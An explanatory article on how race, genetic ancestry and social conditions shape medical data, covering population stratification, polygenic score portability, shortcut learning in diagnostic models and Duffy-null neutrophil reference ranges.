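# How Ancestry, Body Differences and Social Conditions Carry Race into Medical Data and Clinical Prediction

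## What race, ancestry and confounding mean in medical data

Medical data can carry information about a patient's race even when nobody has entered race as a variable. In 2022 a team of radiologists and computer scientists reported that neural networks, programs that learn patterns from many labelled examples, can identify a patient's recorded race from X-rays in which radiologists cannot see it. Understanding where that information comes from, and whether it distorts a diagnosis, first requires knowing what "race" in a medical record measures.

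### Race, ethnicity, ancestry and population structure

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private institutions that advise the government, set up a committee of 17 specialists to examine how geneticists describe groups of people. The committee's *Glossary* defines race as a social and political system for classifying and ranking people. The system rests on beliefs about shared ancestry and innate similarity, and it varies from country to country. Ethnicity sorts people by claims of a shared heritage, often a cultural one such as a language or religion.

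Genetic ancestry is the set of lines of descent through which a person inherited their DNA. Nobody can observe those lines directly, so geneticists estimate them by comparing a person's DNA with reference samples from around the world. A sample has population structure when the frequencies of gene variants differ systematically between groups within it because the members of each group share descent. A study that pools Finnish and Sardinian volunteers has population structure, although nearly all of them might tick "White" on an American form.

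In a hospital database, race is a category selected on a form. The usual American categories go back to a 1977 directive of the Office of Management and Budget, which wanted federal agencies to keep uniform statistics, according to the National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023). Patients often choose the category themselves, but Khan, Gogarten and colleagues (2022) warn in *Recommendations on the use and reporting of race, ethnicity, and ancestry* that a care provider or data collector may have guessed it from a person's looks. They add that the options on the form limit the answer, and that the same person may answer differently some years later. Guesses also depend on who makes them. Mersha and Abebe (2015), in *Self-reported race/ethnicity in the age of genomic research*, cite studies in Cuba in which family doctors tended to put a person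 in a darker colour category than other health workers did.

### How far race and ancestry coincide

Any two human genomes differ at roughly 1 site in 1,000, or about 3 million positions. Most of these differences involve common variants found in many parts of the world. The frequencies of these variants change gradually with distance, with somewhat larger steps across oceans and mountains. The National Academies committee found very few variants that are nearly universal in one broad region and absent elsewhere, so a single variant is usually weak evidence of where a person's ancestors lived.

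Many genetic variants together can identify a person's population even when each one is a weak clue. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 55% in one population and 45% in another of equal size. Guessing a person's population from that variant in one copy of their genome will be right 55% of the time. With 100 such independent variants, choosing the population that most of them point to is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,000 it is right about 99.9% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to any data with many weak clues, and it explains why a computer can often tell which population a genome comes from even though human groups differ very little genetically.

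The largest test of how well recorded race matches ancestry uses *All of Us*, a US research programme that aims to collect DNA and health records from at least a million people. In *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025) estimated the ancestry of 230,016 unrelated participants and compared it with the categories the participants had chosen. The table gives the average ancestry shares for five of those categories, with standard deviations in brackets to show how much individuals vary around the average.

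| Category chosen by participants | Average ancestry shares (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Black or African American | African 82.7% (10.9), European 14.3% (9.4) |
| White | European 90% (5.6), South Asian 8.4% (2.9) |
| Hispanic or Latino | European 50.0% (19.2), Native American 31.4% (22.6), African 13.5% (17.3) |
| Asian | East Asian 68.4% (42.8), South Asian 24.7% (38.0) |
| Middle Eastern or North African | European 65.6% (14.6), South Asian 26.5% (15.3) |

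The spreads matter more than the averages. Those in the "Asian" row are very large because the category combines people of almost entirely East Asian descent with people of almost entirely South Asian descent, so the average describes hardly anyone in it. "Hispanic or Latino" covers nearly every possible mixture of ancestry from three continents, and the mixture varies by place. Native American ancestry averages 45.6% among Hispanic participants in California and 16.6% in New York. The Black and White categories vary less, but 483 of the Black participants (about 1%) had at least half European ancestry, and 29 of roughly 124,000 White participants had at least half African ancestry. Local communities can also differ greatly from the national average. Mersha and Abebe reproduce older estimates in which the European share of ancestry among African Americans ranges from 3.5% in the isolated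 Sea Islands of South Carolina to 35% in Seattle.

About 93% of the genetic variance in the *All of Us* sample lay within the race and ethnicity categories. When Gouveia and colleagues plotted participants along the main axes of genetic difference, they saw gradients that ran across the categories. Earlier plots of the programme's data appeared to show separate clusters, but they were made with UMAP, a technique that keeps near neighbours together but distorts larger distances, and so can exaggerate gaps. For the All of Us Research Program's *Genomic & Multi-omic Research Data Quality Report*, which covers the 535,662 genomes in the June 2026 release, the programme's data managers trained a classifier to match each genome to one of six reference populations. It could not place 40,029 people (7.5%) with the confidence they required.

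Race is still some guide to ancestry in the United States. In the national health survey data used in *Population Stratification in the Context of Diverse Epidemiologic Surveys Sans Genome-Wide Data*, more than 97.5% of participants who called themselves non-Hispanic White clustered with European reference samples. But race can mislead when applied to individuals and families. The dataset in *Insights from the Biorepository and Integrative Genomics pediatric resource* includes pairs of people who reported different races but are as closely related as half-siblings.

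Agreement between recorded race and genetic ancestry also depends on who estimates the ancestry. Prettyman, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating genetic ancestry into clinical care*, compared the race in the health records of several hundred volunteers in San Francisco with four separate ancestry estimates. Their best estimate showed at least 90% agreement with the record for 89% of the volunteers. One commercial company's estimate reached that level for only 2.6%, and it did not reach even 75% agreement for any of the 326 White volunteers. This probably reflects the company's method, or the way the researchers regrouped its finer regions, rather than the volunteers themselves. Only nine of the people compared were Black, so the study is a poor guide to how well records and estimates agree for Black patients. It does show that "genetic ancestry" in a dataset is also an estimate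 and contains errors.

The National Academies committee concluded that researchers should not use race as a proxy for human genetic variation or assign ancestry labels to people based on their race. Its remit covered genetics research but not clinical care, so the recommendation does not settle whether a formula used by doctors should include race.

### The causal picture

Recorded race correlates with genetic ancestry, social treatment and place of care. Each of these three causes affects the measurement that a model receives, the patient's true disease, and the label, which is the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. The race recorded on a form has no direct effect on the patient's body.

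A variant inherited through ancestry may lower a healthy person's blood count without changing their risk of disease, while other variants raise that risk. If a doctor diagnoses the disease from the blood count, the harmless variant also affects the diagnostic label. Social treatment, which here includes income, insurance, housing and discrimination, can make people ill and can also keep their illness out of the record. A patient who cannot afford a scan may have a tumour for years without a recorded diagnosis, and by the time of the scan the tumour is larger and looks different. Hospitals differ in their machines, in how carefully they follow up patients, and in how readily their doctors record a given diagnosis.

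Ancestry, body differences and social conditions affect one another. Ancestry influences skin colour, other people react to skin colour, and income and neighbourhood largely determine which hospital a person uses. The National Academies committee notes that human genotypes are not randomly distributed across environments, so genetic and environmental effects are correlated. They are still separate causes. Khan and colleagues give the example of two African Americans who may find it equally hard to get adequate health care, even though one has mostly European ancestors and the other has hardly any.

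Using data from *All of Us*, Gouveia and colleagues tested whether ancestry predicts height and body mass index (weight relative to height), then added social variables such as education, income and postcode area. The associations with ancestry generally weakened, as expected if social conditions partly explained them. Adding race and ethnicity, together with country of birth, improved the fit further, so those answers seem to reflect aspects of people's surroundings that income and postcode don't capture. But among participants with at least 50% Native American ancestry, adding race and ethnicity made the fit worse, because 99.6% of them had identified as Hispanic or Latino. When nearly everyone with a given ancestry gives the same answer, the data contain almost nobody who could help separate the effects of ancestry from those of race and ethnicity.

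The same analysis shows the problem with treating a continent as a single cause. West-Central African ancestry was associated with a higher body mass index and East African ancestry with a lower one, so a single variable for "African ancestry" would have combined two opposite associations.

### Confounders, mediators, proxies and shortcuts

A confounder is a variable that influences both the input and the outcome, creating an association between them that is not cause and effect. Ancestry is a confounder in genetic studies. If a disease is more common in one population because of diet, any harmless genetic variant that is also more common in that population will appear to be linked to the disease, so geneticists routinely adjust for ancestry.

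A mediator is a variable on the path between a cause and its effect. *Ethnic diversity in precision medicine* (Misra, 2025) reviews evidence that fat around the liver and other organs may explain part of the high risk of type 2 diabetes in East Asian populations. In one large study, East Asian participants with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2 had the same diabetes risk as European participants with a BMI of 30. After the researchers adjusted for a genetic score that reflects an unfavourable distribution of fat, the equivalent BMI for East Asian participants rose to 28.5. The adjustment narrowed the gap from 5.8 points to 1.5 by removing one route through which ancestry may affect risk.

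Adjusting for a confounder and adjusting for a mediator are the same statistical operation, but the first removes a false association and the second removes part of a real effect. An analyst generally cannot tell from the data alone which has happened, and needs an argument about which variables cause which.

A proxy is a measured variable that carries information about another variable that is unmeasured or withheld. For years, doctors estimated kidney function with a formula that raised the result by 16% for Black patients. Misra explains that the formula used race as a proxy for muscle mass, which nobody had measured, and that no confirmed causal evidence supported the supposed link between them.

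A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A model for detecting pneumonia can do well in that hospital by recognising the machine, but it will fail in a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. Race can act as a shortcut in the same way if a model can detect it and the label is more common in one racial group.

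### How a model can look useful while knowing nothing about the disease

Most diagnostic models give each patient a score, and a score at or above the decision threshold counts as a positive result. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition who get a positive result. A lower threshold detects more of the people who have the condition but usually raises the false positive rate.

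Because the threshold is a choice, researchers often summarise a model with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on it. The AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 30% of A and 10% of B have a disease. A model's only input is group membership, so it gives everyone in A a score of 0.3 and everyone in B a score of 0.1. There are 400 sick people (300 in A, 100 in B) and 1,600 healthy people (700 in A, 900 in B), which makes 640,000 possible pairs of one sick and one healthy person.

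- In 300 × 900 = 270,000 pairs the sick person is in A and the healthy one in B, and the model ranks them correctly.
- In 100 × 700 = 70,000 pairs it is the other way round, and the model ranks them wrongly.
- In the remaining 300,000 pairs both people belong to the same group and their scores tie.

The AUROC is therefore (270,000 + 150,000) / 640,000, or about 0.66. Within each group, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The model cannot distinguish sick people from healthy people within either group, although the pooled AUROC suggests modest diagnostic ability. Its scores also pass a common check for accuracy, since 30% of the people who receive a score of 0.3 have the disease.

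With a threshold of 0.2, the model classifies everyone in group A as positive and everyone in group B as negative. Across both groups, it detects 75% of the people with the disease, with a false positive rate of 44%. The false positive rate is 100% in group A and zero in group B, where the model misses all 100 people who have the disease.

The result does not depend on why the two prevalences differ. If the disease were equally common in both groups but doctors had missed most of the cases in B, the labels could still show 30% and 10%, and the model would score the same 0.66 by reproducing the missed diagnoses. The model also does not need the group as an input, because a network that can recover race from an X-ray can produce these scores. Real models' predictions probably reflect both the disease and the group, and a pooled AUROC does not separate the two.

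## How population structure distorts genetic and clinical predictions

Geneticists were among the first to encounter predictions that reflect a patient's group rather than the disease, because DNA contains so many traces of descent. Several of the standard remedies come from their field. Population structure can make a harmless variant look like a cause of disease, and it can make a prediction that works in one population fail in another.

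### Why variant frequencies differ between populations

A parent has two copies of most genes and passes one of them to each child at random. A variant's frequency therefore changes slightly at random from one generation to the next, even if the variant has no effect. This change, called genetic drift, is faster in small populations. Among 500 people, who have 1,000 copies of a gene between them, a variant at 50% typically shifts by about 1.6 percentage points in a generation. Among five million people, it typically shifts by about 0.016 points.

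When two populations rarely exchange members, they drift separately and their variant frequencies become more different. Migration makes the frequencies more similar again. When populations mix, a variant's frequency among the descendants is the average of the original frequencies, weighted by ancestry. If a variant has a frequency of 80% in one population and 20% in another, its frequency should be about 68% in a mixed population with four-fifths of its ancestry from the first. Natural selection also changes frequencies, sometimes sharply at particular genes. In the *All of Us* data, Gouveia and colleagues found that the five main axes of genetic difference reflected variants across the whole genome, while some of the smaller axes mostly reflected the lactase gene, which affects whether adults can digest milk, or a cluster of immune genes.

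The usual measure of how far populations have separated is FST, the fixation index. For a single variant, it is the share of the total variance that lies between populations. With two populations of equal size, variant frequencies p₁ and p₂, and an average frequency p:

FST = (p₁ − p₂)² / 4p(1 − p)

A variant with a frequency of 55% in one population and 45% in another has an FST of 0.01, so 99% of its variance lies within the populations. At 80% and 20%, the FST is 0.36. Average human values are much closer to the first figure. Gouveia and colleagues cite values of around 0.1 between populations on different continents. They measured an average of 0.042 between American race and ethnicity categories, which probably differ less because many Americans have mixed ancestry. In earlier studies they review, 84–95% of human genetic variation was within populations.

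### How weak clues add up

DNA can reveal ancestry even though these shares are small, because FST describes one variant at a time. Weak clues, such as a variant with a frequency of 55% in one group and 45% in another, add up quickly when many are combined, as in the earlier example.

Features that vary continuously, such as a blood value, a bone measurement or the brightness of part of an image, add up in the same way. Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread in two groups, and the group means differ by d standard deviations. Take one random person from each group. The difference between their two values has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two people add. The chance that the person from the group with the higher mean has the higher value is the AUROC for telling the groups apart:

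AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Adding together k independent features, each with the same d, multiplies the gap between the group means by k but the standard deviation by only √k. The sum therefore separates the groups by d√k standard deviations.

A feature with an AUROC of 0.55 has a d of about 0.18 and is nearly useless by itself. Combining ten such features gives an AUROC of 0.65 if they are independent, combining 100 gives 0.90, and combining 1,000 leaves almost no errors. Correlated features add less. If every pair among the 100 features has a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their sum reaches only about 0.65, the same as ten independent features, and adding thousands more would hardly improve it. Neighbouring pixels tend to be correlated, and so do neighbouring gene variants, so they contain less information than their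 number suggests.

### A variant that appears to cause disease

In a hypothetical example, two populations each have 1,000 people. To keep the counting simple, each person has one copy of a gene. In population A, 80% of people carry one variant of the gene and 20% have a disease. In population B, 20% carry the variant and 5% have the disease. The variant has no effect, so carriers and non-carriers in the same population have the same risk.

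| | Carriers with the disease | Non-carriers with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Population A | 160 of 800 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Population B | 10 of 200 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Both together | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

In the pooled sample, the odds of disease are 170 to 830 for carriers and 80 to 920 for non-carriers, an odds ratio of about 2.4. Within each population, the odds ratio is exactly 1. A chi-square test on the pooled sample gives 37, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about once in a billion tests. Researchers who scan the whole genome usually accept a result as a discovery if that probability is below 5 in 100 million, so this harmless variant would pass easily. Recruiting more people from the same two populations would make the false result look more certain.

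As a model's only input, the variant would also seem to predict the disease in the pooled data, with an AUROC of 0.60, but within each population its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Adding more variants of this kind would identify the population more reliably and raise the pooled AUROC towards 0.67, the highest value possible from knowing the population alone.

Bouaziz, Ambroise and Guedj (2011) point out in *Accounting for Population Stratification in Practice* that structure can also hide a true effect. For example, the variant could be protective in the same two populations, with the same overall disease rates. In population A, 135 of the 800 carriers and 65 of the 200 non-carriers would fall ill. In population B, 5 of the 200 carriers and 45 of the 800 non-carriers would. The variant would cut the odds of disease by more than half in both populations. Yet in the pooled sample, 14%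 of carriers would be ill compared with 11% of non-carriers, so the protective variant would look harmful.

### Four ways to correct for structure

Geneticists call this kind of confounding population stratification. One early remedy was to study families, but recruiting patients' relatives is laborious, and researchers needed ever larger samples to detect weaker effects. They therefore looked for corrections that would work with unrelated people.

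**Genomic control** assumes that most variants have nothing to do with the disease. If their test results are still larger than chance predicts, population structure is a likely reason. The analyst estimates an inflation factor, λ, from markers across the genome and divides every chi-square value by it. If typical values were twice what chance predicts, λ would be 2, and the 37 in the example would fall to 18.5. That result would no longer count as a discovery, although chance would produce a value at least that large only about once in 60,000 tests.

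The method is weak because it corrects all variants by the same factor. The variant in the example differs between the populations far more than most variants do, so an average correction leaves much of its false signal in place. A variant that is equally common in both populations has no false signal, yet its test statistic is also halved. According to *A method to correct for population structure using a segregation model*, genomic control can be too strict or too lenient, depending on the markers the analyst chooses.

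**Principal components** describe structure person by person. The analyst arranges the data in a table with a row for each person and a column for each variant, then finds the weighted sum of variants on which people differ most. A person's value on that sum is their first principal component. The second component captures as much of the remaining difference as possible, and so on. The analyst then adds the top ten or twenty components to the regression as covariates, so that it compares people with similar ancestry. In the example, the first component would separate population A from population B, and adjusting for it would return the odds ratio to about 1. *Mixed logistic regression in genome-wide association studies* calls the method's arrival in 2006, in a program called EIGENSTRAT, a major breakthrough. Khan and colleagues add that because the components are continuous, researchers don't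 have to sort participants into groups and can keep people with no recorded race in the study.

Principal components work best for broad, old differences between populations. *Genome-wide association studies have problems due to confounding* (Young, 2024) explains that subtler population structure is difficult to detect and remove.

**Mixed models** use the genetic similarity between every pair of people in the sample. They represent a person's trait as the sum of the variant's effect, a background contribution from the rest of the genome, and noise. In the model, two people's background contributions correlate in proportion to their genetic similarity. If carriers of a variant are unusually similar across the rest of their genomes, the model assigns much of their shared risk to the background. This adjusts for close relatives and distant ancestry in one step, but adjusts for surroundings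 only to the extent that people with similar genomes also live in similar conditions.

**Within-family comparison** avoids this problem. Siblings have the same parents, and chance decides which of a parent's two gene copies each receives. If siblings with the variant are ill more often than their siblings without it, neither the family's ancestry nor its neighbourhood can be the reason. *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* (Veller and Coop, 2024) shows that some bias can remain because of other variants in the same genome. Young describes this bias as generally minimal, since most pairs of variants lie on different chromosomes and parents pass those on independently.

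Adjusting for the parents' genes makes estimates less precise. In *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* (2026), a study of Norwegian families, the adjustment made standard errors 38% larger on average, and making up for that would take about 1.9 times as many people. Of 98 variants that had passed the significance threshold for height, only 5 still passed after the adjustment. The other 93 could still be real associations, because the loss of precision alone would put a variant that had only just passed well below the threshold.

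A better guide is whether the estimated effects shrink when siblings are compared. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (Howe, Nivard and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary and within-family estimates for 25 traits, using 178,086 siblings. The within-family effects were smaller for height, education, smoking and depressive symptoms. For most molecular traits, such as LDL cholesterol, the two kinds of estimate broadly agreed. Population structure doesn't account for some of the shrinkage, because sibling comparisons also remove the effects of parents' genes on the home and of people choosing partners like themselves. Still, the pattern suggests that a genetic prediction of cholesterol is less distorted than one of depression.

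All four methods suit regression, where the analyst can separate a covariate from the variant of interest. *Decoding the genomic symphony* (2025) warns that some machine-learning models blend the two, and neural networks need their own corrections.

### What happened to the height scores

A polygenic score adds up a person's genetic variants, each weighted by its estimated effect on a trait. From 2012, several research groups reported that average polygenic scores for height rise from southern to northern Europe, and more steeply than genetic drift could explain. They concluded that natural selection had favoured tallness in the north. Most of the weights came from GIANT, a consortium that had combined 79 studies with 253,288 participants. Each study had corrected for population structure with principal components.

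Two teams re-examined the claim in 2019: Berg, Harpak and colleagues, in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, and Sohail, Maier and colleagues, in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*. Both recalculated the weights from UK Biobank, a health database of nearly 500,000 UK residents, relying mainly on about 337,000 participants of British ancestry. Berg and colleagues found no north–south gradient with any of the four versions of the UK Biobank weights they tried. Sohail and colleagues found that the differences between populations became much smaller and that the ranking of populations changed.

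Sohail and colleagues found that the two sets of weights were almost the same, with an estimated genetic correlation of 0.94. But in GIANT, variants that are more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to have weights that predicted greater height, and in UK Biobank they did not. If northern Europeans are taller partly because of their environment, the weight of every variant that happens to be more common in the north will be shifted very slightly toward greater height. In a score of 1,700 variants, errors in the same direction add up to 1,700 times the typical error, while independent random errors add up to only about 41 times. A bias too small to matter in the search for individual variants can therefore dominate a comparison of average scores.

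Sibling comparisons should be immune to this bias, yet a sibling study had seemed to confirm the gradient. Its investigators traced the result to a software error that had left population structure in the estimates. The gradient was absent from their corrected data.

Berg and colleagues also analysed the British participants without correcting for structure, and the gradient still did not appear. When they used weights from all UK Biobank participants of European ancestry, corrected with a mixed model, a weak east–west trend returned. The more uniform sample therefore seems to have mattered more than the correction method.

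These results removed the evidence for strong selection on height but did not rule out selection. Sohail and colleagues still found a weaker north–south difference among the variants with the best evidence of an effect, and Howe and colleagues later reported signs of selection for tallness in their sibling data.

Two populations can differ in how common genetic variants are without differing in their average inherited tendency toward a trait. Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk*, simulated pairs of populations separated for 1,000 generations. When the trait had evolved by drift, frequency differences accounted for 4.8% of the genetic variance on average, and their size was unrelated to the gap between the populations' average genetic values. A population may have more trait-raising variants at some places in the genome and fewer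 at others, so the differences largely cancel.

### Why polygenic scores lose accuracy with genetic distance

Doctors would like to use polygenic scores to estimate a patient's risk of disease. But most people in the studies behind these scores have European ancestry, and the scores are less accurate for everyone else.

The most important reason genetic predictions lose accuracy in a different population is that studies usually find a marker near the causal variant, not the variant itself. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, and the resulting correlation is called linkage disequilibrium. Suppose that 90% of people with a certain marker in the training population also carry the causal variant next to it. The marker is then given a large weight. In a population with a different history, only half of the people with the marker may carry the causal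 variant, so the same weight would be too large.

Variant frequencies also differ between populations. A variant that many people in the training population carry and many lack may be nearly universal or nearly absent in another population, so it cannot distinguish people there. A variant that is rare in the training data receives no weight, even if it is important in another population. The effect of a variant may also depend on diet, medical care or other surroundings.

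Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, trained scores for 84 traits on white British participants in UK Biobank and applied them to 36,778 patients in Los Angeles. They used principal components to measure each patient's genetic distance from the centre of the training sample. The correlation between this distance and estimated accuracy averaged −0.95 across the traits. Even among patients of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the nearest tenth. The nearest tenth of Hispanic patients had about the same accuracy as the most distant tenth of European patients, so a single accuracy figure for each group would be wrong for many people in both. The accuracy estimates are upper limits, because the method assumes that each variant has the same effect in everyone.

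*Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (2025) covers 52 traits and reports that polygenic scores trained on people of European ancestry kept 51% of their predictive power in people of South Asian ancestry, 37% in people of East Asian ancestry and 24% in people of African ancestry. Differences in linkage disequilibrium and allele frequency explained 82% of the loss in the African-ancestry group, but only 34% in the East Asian group and 25% in the South Asian group. Scores for smoking and other substance use kept even less of their accuracy, an average of 3.8%, in *All of Us* participants of African ancestry, according to *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026). "African ancestry" is a crude label, since *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* (2023)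 reports that accuracy varies as much between populations within Africa as between continental groups elsewhere.

Genetic distance predicts the accuracy of polygenic scores much less well for individual patients than for groups. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, tested scores on 69,500 UK Biobank participants outside the training sample. For height, accuracy fell steadily across bands of increasing genetic distance, as expected, but distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in the size of individual errors.

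The two findings are compatible. Suppose that a score explains 20% of the variance in a trait for people near the training sample and 5% for an equal number of people far from it. The score loses three-quarters of its predictive power, but the average squared error rises only from 0.80 to 0.95 of the trait's variance. Individual errors vary so widely that distance would explain about 0.4% of their variation. Most of any one person's error comes from variation that the score fails to explain in both groups.

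For most of the 15 traits that Wang and colleagues studied, a measure of neighbourhood deprivation explained more of the error in individual predictions than genetic distance did. Social conditions may therefore account for part of the fall in accuracy between ancestry groups.

The decline also depends on the trait. Accuracy for weight peaked at intermediate distances, while accuracy for white blood cell counts dropped almost to zero a short distance from the training sample. Wang and colleagues re-estimated the effects of individual variants among the nearer test participants. The effect had changed direction for 31.7% of the variants in the score for lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, compared with 9.6% in the score for triglycerides, a blood fat. They suspect that infections, which differ between places and periods, have changed the genetics of immunity unusually fast.

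Besides losing accuracy, scores can shift up or down for a whole group. Ding and colleagues found that scores changed with genetic distance for 82 of the 84 traits, and for 30 traits they moved in the opposite direction to the trait itself. African American patients, for example, had higher scores for neutrophils (another type of white blood cell) but lower actual counts, partly because the score lacked a variant that has a strong effect but is rare in Europeans. If the same decision threshold is used for everyone, such a shift changes how many people in each group count as high-risk, whether or not their true risk differs.

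Some researchers correct for this by adjusting the average and spread of the scores according to ancestry. Kleman and colleagues tried the adjustment on a score for skin pigmentation, a trait with clear genetic differences between populations, and it removed all differences between groups. An analyst therefore cannot use the adjusted scores to tell whether a difference is real.

### Genetic ancestry in a clinical risk model

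A clinical model might improve by using ancestry if ancestry describes descent more precisely than race does. Marini, Lena and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of Genetic and Self-Identified Ancestry in Modeling Intracerebral Hemorrhage Risk*, tested this for bleeding in the brain. They used data on 4,935 Black, White and Hispanic Americans, 2,793 of whom had had a haemorrhage. They estimated ancestry from only 15 genetic variants, but chose variants whose frequencies differed by at least 50 percentage points between two of the ancestral populations. Grouping people by these variants alone would have moved 4.1% of the White participants, 2.9% of the Hispanic participants and 2.6% of the Black participants to a different category.

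The basic model used age, sex, high blood pressure and self-identified race or ethnicity. Adding genetic ancestry improved it very little. The Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra variables (lower is better), fell from 6,294 to 6,286. With a risk threshold of 30%, the new model classified 57 people without a haemorrhage better and 9 worse. The net reclassification improvement, which combines such changes among people with and without the disease, was 0.013.

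The researchers had recruited healthy participants to match the patients by race and ethnicity, as well as by age, sex and area. Matching evened out the racial make-up of the two groups, so the researchers could not use the model to measure how well race predicts haemorrhage in the general population. Ancestry could still vary within each racial or ethnic category, and the added variables captured that variation.

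Within the categories, ancestry did track several risk factors, including high blood pressure among Black participants and diabetes among Hispanic participants. In *Leveraging genomic diversity for discovery in an electronic health record linked biobank*, Johnson, Ding and colleagues (2022) examined more than 1,500 diagnoses at a Los Angeles hospital system and found a similar pattern. After they accounted for self-identified race and ethnicity, 259 associations between inferred ancestry and a diagnosis remained.

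Associations between ancestry and disease need not be genetic. Kleman and colleagues discuss a study of African Americans in which 30 diseases were significantly associated with the degree of African ancestry. Risk rose with African ancestry for 28 of them. Kleman and colleagues find this pattern hard to explain by genes, because genetic drift should raise the risk of some diseases and lower that of others. They note that discrimination, income and access to care also vary with ancestry. An ancestry term in a clinical model may therefore reflect unequal living conditions as well as inherited risk.

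## Blood tests affected by variants that differ in frequency between populations

For some tests, a laboratory can look directly for the variant that affects the result instead of relying on a patient's overall ancestry. The Duffy-null variant lowers the count of neutrophils, the white blood cells that attack bacteria, and variants of the gene G6PD lower the result of a standard diabetes test. Neither changes the patient's health in the way the result suggests. Variants of the gene APOL1, however, do damage the kidneys. All three became common in places where they protected people from parasites, so their frequencies follow the history of malaria and sleeping sickness more closely than any racial category.

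### Duffy-null and the neutrophil count

A low neutrophil count, called neutropenia, can be a sign of bone marrow disease or a side effect of a drug, and a very low count puts a patient at risk of fatal infections. British laboratories usually treat 2.0 to 7.5 billion neutrophils per litre of blood as normal, and many doctors diagnose neutropenia below 1.5. All counts in this section are in billions per litre.

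The Duffy-null variant (rs2814778) changes one letter in the DNA sequence that switches on the gene ACKR1. In people with two copies, the gene stays off in developing red blood cells, which then lack a surface protein called Duffy. The malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* uses this protein to enter the cells, so the variant gives partial protection. *ACKR1/Duffy-null genotype testing for clozapine* (Murtough, Stellakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in mice that may explain the low neutrophil counts associated with the variant. Mice without the protein on their red cells produced neutrophils that tended to leave the bloodstream. A blood sample misses these cells, so the count can be low even if the total number in the body is normal.

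The variant accounts for about 84% of gene copies in people of African ancestry, 21–29% in people of Middle Eastern ancestry and less than 1% in Europeans and East Asians. The count falls only in people with two copies, the Duffy-null genotype. *The Duffy-null genotype and risk of infection* (Legge, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) found this genotype in 83% of UK Biobank participants who described themselves as Black. Black participants with the genotype had an average count of 2.82, compared with 4.43 for those without it. Among participants of other ethnicities, the averages were 2.79 and 4.22. The count therefore differed greatly by genotype in both groups, but very little by ethnicity among people with the same genotype.

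The lower counts did not lead to more infections. Among the Black participants, 18.7% of those with the genotype and 22.2% of those without it had a recorded infection. After Legge and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, deprivation and population structure, the rate ratio was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.13). In a much smaller Danish sample, 51.6% of each group had an infection.

The evidence is weaker for the lowest counts. Duffy-null participants with counts between 1.0 and 1.5 had 1.17 times the infection rate of Duffy-null participants with normal counts (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.48). The ratio was 1.25 for people without the genotype in the same range, so the data don't show that such a count is safer for one group than for the other. Only 39 Duffy-null participants had counts below 1.0. *The Duffy-null phenotype in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reviews a somewhat reassuring study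 of 115 children with unexplained neutropenia. The Duffy variant was the cause in 49 of the children, and 29 of these had counts below 0.5, yet they had no more infections than the others over a median of 2.5 years.

### Reference ranges by Duffy status

Laboratories typically set a normal range by testing about 120 healthy people and taking the middle 95% of the results. If few of those people are Duffy-null, the range will be too high for Duffy-null patients.

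*Multinational assessment of absolute neutrophil counts and white blood cell counts* (Hibbs, Chipare and colleagues, 2025) reports neutrophil counts for healthy Duffy-null adults in Namibia, Saudi Arabia, the UK and the United States. The combined range was about 1.2 to 5.4, with no significant difference between the four countries. Local laboratory ranges would have classified 22% of the American participants as neutropenic, 26% of the British, 28% of the Namibian and 51% of the Saudi. The Saudi figure is high partly because the local lower limit is 2.5. In two large biobanks, Black and non-Black people with the genotype had similar counts, so a range based on Duffy status would not need a further adjustment for race.

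The exact limits are less certain. *Establishing Reference Intervals for White Blood Cell and Absolute Neutrophil Counts* (Barouqa, Ashfaq and colleagues, 2026) reports a range of 1.0 to 4.3 from 122 Duffy-null adults in Alabama. Their median was 1.45, compared with medians of about 2.5 to 2.8 in the four-country study. Barouqa and colleagues chose healthy people from hospital records that included a test for the Duffy protein. Doctors sometimes order that test because a patient's count is low, which could have pulled the range down.

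Neutrophil reference ranges that ignore Duffy status have led to unnecessary procedures. At one American medical centre, Black patients with mildly low neutrophil counts had bone marrow biopsies more often than White patients did, according to Borinstein, Agamasu and colleagues (2022) in *Frequency of benign neutropenia among Black versus White individuals*. Each biopsy cost about $6,000, and the procedure is painful.

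The same ranges affect cancer treatment. In *Cancer Trial Eligibility and Therapy Modifications*, Hibbs, Aiken and colleagues (2024) examined 289 late-stage trials and 71 standard treatments intended to cure. 77% of the trials excluded patients, and 54% of the treatments called for dose changes, at neutrophil counts that are normal for Duffy-null people.

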